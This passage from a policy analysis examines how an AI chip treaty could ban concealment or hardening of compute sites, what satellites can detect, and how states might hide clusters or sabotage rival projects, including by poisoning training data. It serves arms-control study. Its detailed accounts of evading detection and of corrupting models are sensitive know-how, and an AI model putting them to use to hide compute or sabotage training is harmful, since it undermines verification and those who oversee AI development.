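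This would also make the 20 annual inspections more effective. If 1,000 buildings in a country drew enough power to run a large cluster, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. If the buildings were undisguised and observers could rule out 980 from above, inspectors could visit the remaining 20 in one year. The ban would also help during the first 120 days, before the registers exist, and whenever China or the United States vetoed an inspection.

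A ban on deliberate concealment would do almost nothing to expose small clusters. Seventeen H100s fit in a few servers, which any office building can hide without special measures. Much of the ban's value therefore depends on how large a site has to be before outside sensors can reliably find it.

Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". They treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement, because these could miss well-hidden data centres or training spread over many small clusters. They put more weight on information from the people involved. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

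Whistleblowers could make a ban on deliberate concealment easier to enforce, because an engineer ordered to disguise a building could supply evidence of intent. MIRI's proposed treaty would protect people who report concealed chips and undeclared data centres, and would oblige other states to offer them asylum. It is unclear how many people in an authoritarian state would take the risk.

### Binding private companies

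Governments controlled the missiles that SALT limited, but private companies own many of the largest AI compute sites. A treaty binds only the states that sign it, so each state would need domestic laws to make its companies comply.

Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms, and that it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also cite industries that already have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. If an owner refused to move its chips, the government might be able to take them under the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to seize private property for public use with fair compensation.

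These examples show that the United States could regulate data centres this way using its own inspectors. Admitting foreign inspectors to a company's main site would be a larger step, though the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for international inspectors.

The concealment ban does not clearly cover companies. Article IV forbids a state to conduct a banned training run or to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, but Article X only commits each party not to use concealment measures. If a company hid a cluster from its own government, the government would have breached its duty under Article V to declare every cluster, but it would not clearly have breached Article X. A better draft would extend the concealment ban to companies in the same words as Article IV.

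A rogue company may also be hard to distinguish from a government project that uses a company as cover. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers and host governments responsible for reporting violations. Because a government should normally learn of a hidden cluster before foreigners do, its silence would suggest it was involved. That inference is weaker for a cluster of 17 chips than for one of 100,000, which would need a large power supply and many workers.

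### No rule against hardening

None of these proposals requires sites to be declared, open to inspection and unhardened. MIRI's two versions come closest, since they require declaration and inspection and limit dispersal, but neither forbids a state from putting its declared chips under a mountain. Such a site could comply with every rule in Article V if it was registered and inspectors could reach it in time. The drafters want other states to be able to disable the chips, and hardening would make that more difficult.

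Baker and colleagues, by contrast, seem to allow hardening and might even encourage it. They recognise that a rival could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk. They add that states could reduce the danger through "deterrence and shielding". Permission to protect its sites could make a government that fears attack more willing to declare them. But that protection would make the declaration worth much less to a government that relies on being able to stop a rival's breakout by force.

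## What would count as concealment at an AI site, and what could be detected

A state breaches a ban on deliberate concealment only by hiding something the other side's sensors could otherwise have seen. At a missile field, this included silos, launchers and flight tests. AI compute sites look quite different, and most of the public evidence on what can be detected there comes from private analysts working with commercial satellite images since late 2025.

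### What shows from outside

Construction is the easiest stage to see. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof, and install power and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed these steps at a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Images taken during construction may also show where the racks will stand, which the roof later hides from above.

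Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a finished AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Cooling is the most useful, and it usually shows as large fans on the roof or beside the building. Epoch's analysts count the cooling units and estimate the power the computers use:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

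The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

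The method has also worked in China, where fewer documents are public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The analysts concluded that one building was running by June 2025 because satellite images showed the coloured smears that spinning fans leave. They later used water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as further evidence. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing power. One of its three zones lacked the cooling that AI work needs. But Huawei was not trying to hide the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one building passed its completion checks.

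Power equipment can show whether an owner is keeping to a rule. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. By October, satellite images showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists expects thermal images to help too, since a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

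Finding a site that nobody has reported is much harder. The Federation considers satellite images well suited to following construction at a known location, but not to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites by luck, as when a search for a Meta site in Ohio also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

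Epoch's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that its database held 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent in September 2026 and 46 percent by 3 December. The last estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, so much of the missing capacity is probably at sites it has not looked for. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites, because they have spies, intercepted communications and better satellites.

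### What stays out of sight

Satellite images do not show which chips a site holds or what they are doing. The equipment outside indicates only how much power a site could use, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre's average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and often keep the arrangements for a given site secret. A state might therefore know that a rival has a large data centre but not which developer is using it. Satellite images would also not reveal improvements in algorithms.

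These gaps are a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, because a state has to recognise a rival's bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gave four reasons to expect states to misjudge each other:

- Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals.
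- Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, some of which have several sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology, and could itself provoke a conflict.

A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and lose its chance to respond. Arnold thinks the fear of missing something would push both states towards attacking early, and each would know that the other was under the same pressure.

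Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and several other critics the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), published in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agreed that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict but blamed the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They argued that frightened states would attack even sooner without agreed warnings and some means of verification. Replying to a different critic, they wrote that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also pointed out that the most advanced AI development needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have poor security against spies.

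In their main reply, they concede Arnold's factual point, since they do not show that states can see what they would need to see. The point about large, hot buildings is better supported, especially given Epoch's progress since then, but it applies only to hardware. Spies might learn about algorithms, but a government that relied on spies would face Arnold's fourth problem.

Arnold's objection is weaker against a treaty that limits chips and sites. An American official would then have to judge only whether a building held chips that China had not declared, rather than how close China was to superintelligence. A ban on concealment would make undeclared chips easier to detect, but it would not reveal better algorithms. Those would let a state achieve more with the chips it was allowed, and might force negotiators to lower the limits over time.

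### How small a site satellites can find

As the limits fall, inspectors have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which part of enforcement would fail first. They expect that inspectors could still control chips in monitored buildings under low limits, by switching them off if necessary. New chips are also fairly easy to track while so few companies can make them. But hidden chips become much harder to find, because small data centres look like other buildings.

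| Site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Outdoor cooling | Why it does or does not stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

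Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. They take this threshold from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis and say that intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also need a very low rate of false alarms, because most of the buildings checked would not be AI sites.

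The threshold is a limit on electrical power, so more efficient chips will let larger amounts of computing go unnoticed. With chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene site, 10 megawatts would run about 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Whether an undetected small site matters depends on what the treaty prohibits. Satellites would probably miss a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which even a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach. A ban on concealment would therefore help enforce the looser limit much more than the strict one.

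Electricity records could help find smaller sites, because data centres use power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records also belong to the power companies, so a foreign government would need their cooperation or would have to spy on them. A site that generates its own power might not appear in the records.

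### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to estimate the largest cluster a state could be hiding. According to the Epoch AI figures they cite, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had located sites holding only 15 percent of them, but had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

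Researchers could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If one owner had collected all of them in one place, that would be the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This bound is too loose to be very reassuring. If the chips were about as fast as H100s, the hidden cluster would have almost as much capacity as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. It would also use about a gigawatt, so its power supply and cooling would probably reveal it. Physical signs may therefore limit the size of a single hidden site more tightly than the production figures do.

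The bound also assumes that owners keep their known chips in known places. Epoch traced the 15.7 million chips to owners, not to buildings. A company that openly owned a million chips could put 100,000 of them in an undeclared site, and those chips would still count as traced. The same is true of chips attributed to China, because the attribution identifies only the country. The figures are more useful for ruling out a large secret buyer than for showing that known buyers have declared every site.

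Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state making an effort could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say this part of the problem has not been studied enough.

### Underwater and underground sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the possibility of hiding a site that large underwater. Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs. A Chinese company, Highlander, operates similar capsules off Hainan.

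An undersea site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. The researchers could not confirm the operation of any capsule that large. Existing undersea cables could power the capsules, and seawater would cool them.

Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have about one every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by cleaning an optical fibre or reseating a connector, which they could not do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect high costs and long delays.

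Such a site would be hard to detect once it was running. In calm water, 150 megawatts of waste heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, or by about 2.4 degrees in summer, when the layers of water mix less. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until it could not be distinguished from natural variation. The electrical equipment would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. That would usually put the buoy inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same sound.

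Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions. The shipyards that could build the capsules are also few and well known. A ban on concealment would therefore be most useful during construction, but it would come too late if a state had finished the work before signing.

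Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a more likely way to evade a treaty than underwater ones, because staff can reach the equipment and the digging could pass for mining or civil construction. They think an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since its deliveries and employees would attract little attention. Finished sites on land may be easier to detect than underwater ones, but their construction is harder to distinguish from other projects. The researchers made detailed calculations only for underwater sites, so their ranking of the alternatives is a judgement.

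An underground site would still need electricity and a way to release its heat. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a state could possibly generate the power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It also says that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or bunker. An observer who detected the construction would therefore have grounds for a challenge inspection but not proof of a breach.

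### The signs of a 100,000-chip site

Suppose a state builds an undeclared site on land with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues estimate that a site of this capacity would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, though the figure depends heavily on the chips. The computing equipment alone would need about 81 megawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, and about 210 megawatts with the Huawei chips at Horinger.

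Estimating the Horinger site's capacity from its cooling is uncertain because the result depends on how efficient the chips are. The site's 170 megawatts support about 81,000 H100-equivalents, but could support about 210,000 if the chips were as efficient as Abilene's. The owner could therefore more than double the site's capacity by replacing the chips, with no change visible in satellite images. A ban on concealment would not help, because the owner would have hidden nothing that was visible before.

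The table lists the signs the site would give and whether a ban on deliberate concealment would protect an observer's view of them.

| Sign | What an observer might notice | Protected by the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Cleared land, foundations, and a steel frame | Yes, against covers or disguises meant to defeat observation |
| Cooling | About seven towers like those in Omaha, or many more small chillers | Yes, against hiding or disguising the equipment |
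| Power supply | A substation and power lines, or a power plant on the site | Yes, but an indoor substation may have an ordinary purpose |
| Heat | Warm roofs and exhaust in thermal images | Yes, against steps taken to mask it |
| Activity | Lorries, parked cars, and moving fans | Partly; the state need not make its staff or deliveries conspicuous |
| Communications | Some data entering and leaving the site | Only if hiding it impeded verification |
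| Records | Permits, chip orders, and rental contracts | No; keeping documents private is general secrecy |

Cooling is probably the most valuable sign to protect. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that large cooling systems make these sites hard to hide, which makes a comparison with the secret Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". But the ban would not oblige a state to make its cooling visible. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. This design would breach the ban if a government chose it to mislead satellite analysts but not if a company chose it to save money, and the buildings would look identical in both cases.

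Several missing signs together would be harder to explain than one. A cooling yard might be covered to reduce noise, but if the same building also had its own disguised power plant and no stated purpose, an observer would have better reason to suspect deliberate concealment. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images with inspections and supplier records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips.

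### Hard cases under the SALT test

The table applies the two main parts of the SALT test, purpose and effect on verification, to six cases under a hypothetical treaty that limits chips and requires states to declare their AI compute sites.

| Case | Deliberate concealment? | Does it impede national technical means? | Would another rule fit better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roof | No | Yes, it hides the chips | Yes, a list of equipment that must stay uncovered |
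| Burial for security | Not if protection is the real purpose | Yes, though power and heat may still show | Yes, a rule on hardening |
| Shell company that buys land | It is deliberate, but seldom aimed at verification | Very little | Yes, a duty to declare owners |
| Encrypted traffic | Usually not, since the aim is privacy | Usually very little | Yes, monitoring inside the site |
| Training run split over several sites | Only if the purpose is to avoid detection | Yes, if the sites are too small to find | Yes, counting linked sites together |
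| False declaration | Intent to deceive, but perhaps nothing hidden | Not by itself | Yes, the duty to declare accurately |

An ordinary roof hides the chips from satellites, but its purpose is to keep out the weather. Other coverings are harder to judge. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, and operators in hot countries may put theirs indoors to control the temperature. A new roof over cooling fans would look more suspicious, but it could be meant to reduce noise. SALT II settled a similar argument by banning silo shelters that impeded verification, whatever their purpose. An AI treaty could likewise list the cooling and power equipment that must stay uncovered, so that nobody would have to prove why an owner built a roof.

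Burial is harder to classify because the same earth can protect a site and hide it. A government could say it was guarding against missiles or theft, and the other side could rarely disprove this. Being hidden from satellites would matter much less if the government had declared the site and inspectors could enter. Failing to declare the site would already be a breach, whatever the reason for burying it.

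Companies often use shell companies to keep their plans private. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 American states. In most of them, local officials had signed secrecy agreements and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials said the agreements stopped them from sharing information with their constituents. This secrecy is deliberate, but it conceals the developer's name, and satellite images show the same building whoever owns it. It could slow down a group like Epoch, which relies on permits and company documents, but the treaties' term "national technical means" did not cover reading public documents. Parties that wanted to know who owned a site would need a rule requiring disclosure.

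As with telemetry, encrypting a site's traffic would matter only if the unencrypted data would show that a state was breaking a limit. At most AI sites it would not, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the traffic outside to be modest and intermittent. A ban on encryption like START's would also be far more intrusive at an AI site than for missile telemetry, because the data might include a company's models and its customers' private messages.

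Import AI (2025) reported on research that makes it easier to train one model across distant data centres, and warned that such methods undermine policies based on watching large sites. Companies may split training for innocent reasons, such as using spare electricity in several places. Epoch's best guess in its account of AI data centres was that developers would mostly keep to single sites for the next two years. A state that splits a training run across sites large enough for satellites to find hides no buildings, though it may hide that they are working together. It would have to split a run of 150 to 200 megawatts across at least 15 to 20 sites to keep each below the 10-megawatt threshold, and a ban on concealment would apply only if it had split the run for that purpose. MIRI's rule would count linked buildings as one cluster whatever the motive.

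A state that declares 50,000 chips at a site holding 100,000 means to deceive, but may leave the building and all its equipment in full view. SALT II's broad definition of concealment might cover the lie, but the duty to declare accurately is a simpler basis for a complaint, because the other side would only have to show that the number was wrong. Satellites could help expose the undercount if the site had far more cooling than 50,000 chips could need, but they could not show that a state had lied about what the chips were doing.

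## A pledge not to harden AI sites

A government could declare an AI compute site, admit inspectors and leave its cooling equipment uncovered, yet still put the chips deep inside a mountain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states should formally agree not to fortify their data centres. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper also recommends mutual observation and building data centres far from cities. These measures are meant to keep each side's largest AI projects easy for the other to sabotage.

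### Why a state would stay vulnerable on purpose

The pledge rests on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
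3. They are able to wreck the project before it succeeds.
4. A government that expects this gains little by starting such a project, and may prefer to negotiate.

Hardening undermines the third step. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference and end with missile strikes. Saboteurs might poison the training data, corrupt the model during training, disrupt the software that handles faulty chips, or tamper with cooling and power. Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors with almost no human involvement.

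Hendrycks and Khoja argued in September 2025 that states could already carry out such sabotage. They cited the size of the buildings, the poor security inside them, and the supply of AI hardware, which they thought powerful states could block for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needed for research. If they are right, the pledge required little of governments in 2025, because few developers would have fortified their sites anyway. It would matter more once a government was frightened enough to pay for fortification.

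The other two recommendations limit the damage if deterrence fails. A missile strike on a remote site would kill fewer civilians, which is also a reason to keep missile silos away from cities. Observation would help an attacker tell a dangerous project from the data centres that run everyday services, and avoid striking those data centres.

### The treaty that limited defences

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the ABM Treaty of 1972 as its precedent. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty's logic was that without effective national defences, each superpower would remain exposed to the other's missiles, so neither could strike first without expecting its own destruction.

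Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) prohibited a defence of the whole country, and later articles set limits that the other side could count. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. Each side had more than a thousand land-based missiles, so 100 interceptors could not have stopped a full attack. The treaty also banned mobile defences, rapid reloading, and deploying defences abroad.

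The analogy with AI is flawed because the ABM Treaty left cities exposed but let both governments protect their missiles, with interceptors around a silo field or with stronger silos, whereas the AI pledge would expose the project that rivals fear. Exposed nuclear weapons can tempt an enemy to strike first, which was the main reason for hiding the MX. The temptation is weaker with data centres, because a state that lost its computers would still have its missiles and hackers and could wreck the attacker's computers in return. But a state that thought superintelligence was close might still consider a few months without competition worth an attack.

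On 13 December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said that the greatest threats to the United States and Russia came from terrorists and "rogue states", not from each other. The formal notice, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited "state and non-state entities" that had or wanted weapons of mass destruction. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. In *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, issued at that time, Bush (2002) described the task as defence against "limited missile attacks".

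Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that President Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia. Russia had enough missiles to overwhelm a small defence. The United States left the treaty after 30 years because of threats from countries and groups that were not parties to it.

### Why a concealment ban is not enough

A ban on concealment makes a site easier for a rival to find, while a ban on hardening makes it easier to destroy. A data centre in a disused mine could survive bombing even if it had a public address, a visible substation and a row of cooling towers. A rented warehouse with thin metal walls would have little protection against bombing, but disguised cooling equipment could keep a rival from finding it.

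A ban on concealment is useful even to governments that don't intend to attack, because sanctions and inspections also depend on knowing what a rival has built. A pledge not to harden AI sites helps only governments that might use force or sabotage. A leader who signed one would have to tell voters or generals that a rival must remain able to wreck some of their own country's most expensive buildings.

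The pledge would also need to limit dispersal, because a state could leave every building visible and unprotected but spread its chips over so many buildings that no attack could destroy enough of them. MIRI's draft treaty limits dispersal but has no rule on hardening, so the two proposals would complement each other.

### Deciding what counts as hardening

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI sites "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". Inspectors could not measure how escalatory a change seems, so negotiators would need more specific rules. The table lists possible rules that follow the ABM Treaty's practice of limiting things that can be counted.

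| Feature | Possible rule | How the other side could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No AI chips below an ordinary basement | Satellite images of digging; visits with floor plans | Tunnels that start inside a finished building |
| Blast resistance | Walls and roofs no stronger than local building codes require | Construction drawings; concrete samples | Codes for storms and earthquakes also make buildings stronger |
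| Air defence | No interceptors or jammers within a set distance | Satellite images of launchers and radars | Mobile equipment can arrive quickly |
| Backup systems | Spare power and cooling within commercial norms | Counting generators and cooling units | Companies already keep spares against ordinary failures |
| Hacking and theft | Security that stops criminals but not states | No reliable method | A check would reveal how to break in |

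A limit on depth would be the easiest part of the pledge to check. Digging out space for a large data centre takes a long time and produces a lot of rock, so the other side would have warning of a violation. A state that had buried chips before signing would have to move them or get an exemption.

Air defences are harder to limit because they can also protect other sites nearby. Stargate UAE, a large AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. An interceptor there could protect the base, the computers or both. Building in remote places, as recommended, would help because a missile battery beside an isolated data centre would have no other obvious purpose.

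The rule on hacking would be the hardest to write. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch a project and disrupt it. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise recommends security against terrorists and disloyal employees rather than superpowers.

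A pledge could set its limit using the Rand Corporation's five levels of security for AI developers, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) summarises. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. The top levels are meant for resisting governments. No company had reached the third level by July 2025, so a limit between the third and fourth would still have let every company improve its security.

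But a government could not verify such a ceiling without testing a rival's defences, and the tests would show it how to break in. If its hackers succeeded, it would want to keep that secret. Anyone who finds a software flaw can also exploit it, so a company that left one unrepaired for Chinese intelligence would be leaving it for criminals as well. An intruder with enough access to corrupt a model could often copy it too.

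This pledge would limit some of the protection that a treaty on AI chips would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that countries work together to secure data centres against chip theft, with jointly monitored fences, cameras and gates. A sensible pledge would exempt these measures. The paper also says that better security would ideally prevent the theft of models and algorithms. That goal conflicts with keeping projects open to foreign spies.

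Negotiators might therefore limit only depth, concrete and interceptors, which they can check, and leave out defenses against hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The pledge would then preserve the threat of missile strikes, which is the threat most likely to start a war.

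### A list of soft targets

The first objection is that declaring unfortified sites would give an enemy a convenient list of targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares clusters of data centres that serve the military with the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists, and adds that an enemy could also attack the data centres through cyberspace or their supply chains.

One reply is that a capable enemy already knows where the sites are. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Under the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", it showed where the site was. The location was not public, but according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two informed sources said the map was right. If Iran could find the site, the United States and China can presumably find most of each other's large ones.

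Hendrycks and Khoja add that states would probably prefer "mutual visibility and leverage" to a race in which each side assumes the worst. A government that knows which site holds a dangerous project has less reason to attack every site.

These replies work better for locations than for details. A declaration might also show which building holds the newest chips and which cooling plant serves it, which would make a small attack more effective. Washington and Beijing could exchange this information privately, as Washington and Moscow did with the coordinates of missile bases under START I. That would keep the information from Iran, but not from the rival that the pledge is meant to help.

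### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

The second objection is that an unfortified site is exposed to everyone, including attackers who have not signed the pledge. This became a practical problem on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

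A later attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. On 21 July Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again, saying the company supported American military intelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres by August, including one in Iran. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

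The Emirates responded by considering almost everything a no-hardening pledge would forbid. They had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometres with 5 gigawatts of power. In September 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that officials would probably spread most of the campus across the country. They were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and storing the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

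A defender of the pledge could reply that it need not ban all protection. Hendrycks and Khoja object only to drastic hardening, and the ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors. A pledge could permit enough defence to stop a few drones but not a superpower's missiles. Putin's mild reaction when the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2001 suggests that a large power can tolerate a rival's small defences when it is confident of getting through them.

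But modest defences may not satisfy a site's owner. An insurance executive told CNN that little can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones. Brookings found that protection is available but costly, and might not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. An owner who cannot rely on interceptors has more reason to build underground, and a deep enough site would also be hard for China or the United States to destroy.

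The objection has less force for sites in the United States and China. Vogt and Kollars expect both countries to keep most of their data centres at home, where only the most aggressive attacks would reach them. A pledge could therefore apply to home territory and exempt countries at risk of war. But American companies could then put their most important chips in a fortified site in the Gulf. The ABM Treaty closed a similar loophole by forbidding each side to deploy its defences abroad. An AI pledge would likewise need to cover foreign sites that served either party.

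The strikes also weaken one of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments. They wrote that a state which hardened its AI development despite warnings would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. Since March 2026, a government has had an obvious defensive reason to build a bunker for its computers. A signed pledge could restore some of hardening's value as a sign of hostile intentions, because a state that started digging would be breaking a specific promise.

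### Whether sabotage deters

The third objection is that the threat the pledge preserves may not work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger for retaliation, a triggering act that everyone can see, a way to tell who did it, and a shared understanding of the situation. They consider the other three doubtful: the victim's ability to strike back after an attack, the near certainty that retaliation succeeds, and a low risk of losing control of the weapons.

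Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this is the wrong test, because a state that sabotages an AI project is preventing a threat, not retaliating for an attack. It does not need to prove who attacked whom, and its own AI project does not need to survive a first strike. They also argued that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

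The reply deals well with attribution and the survival of forces. But the success of an attack matters more when its purpose is prevention. Nuclear retaliation can deter aggression without being able to undo it, by threatening harm that outweighs the gains, whereas sabotage has to stop the project or at least delay it long enough to matter.

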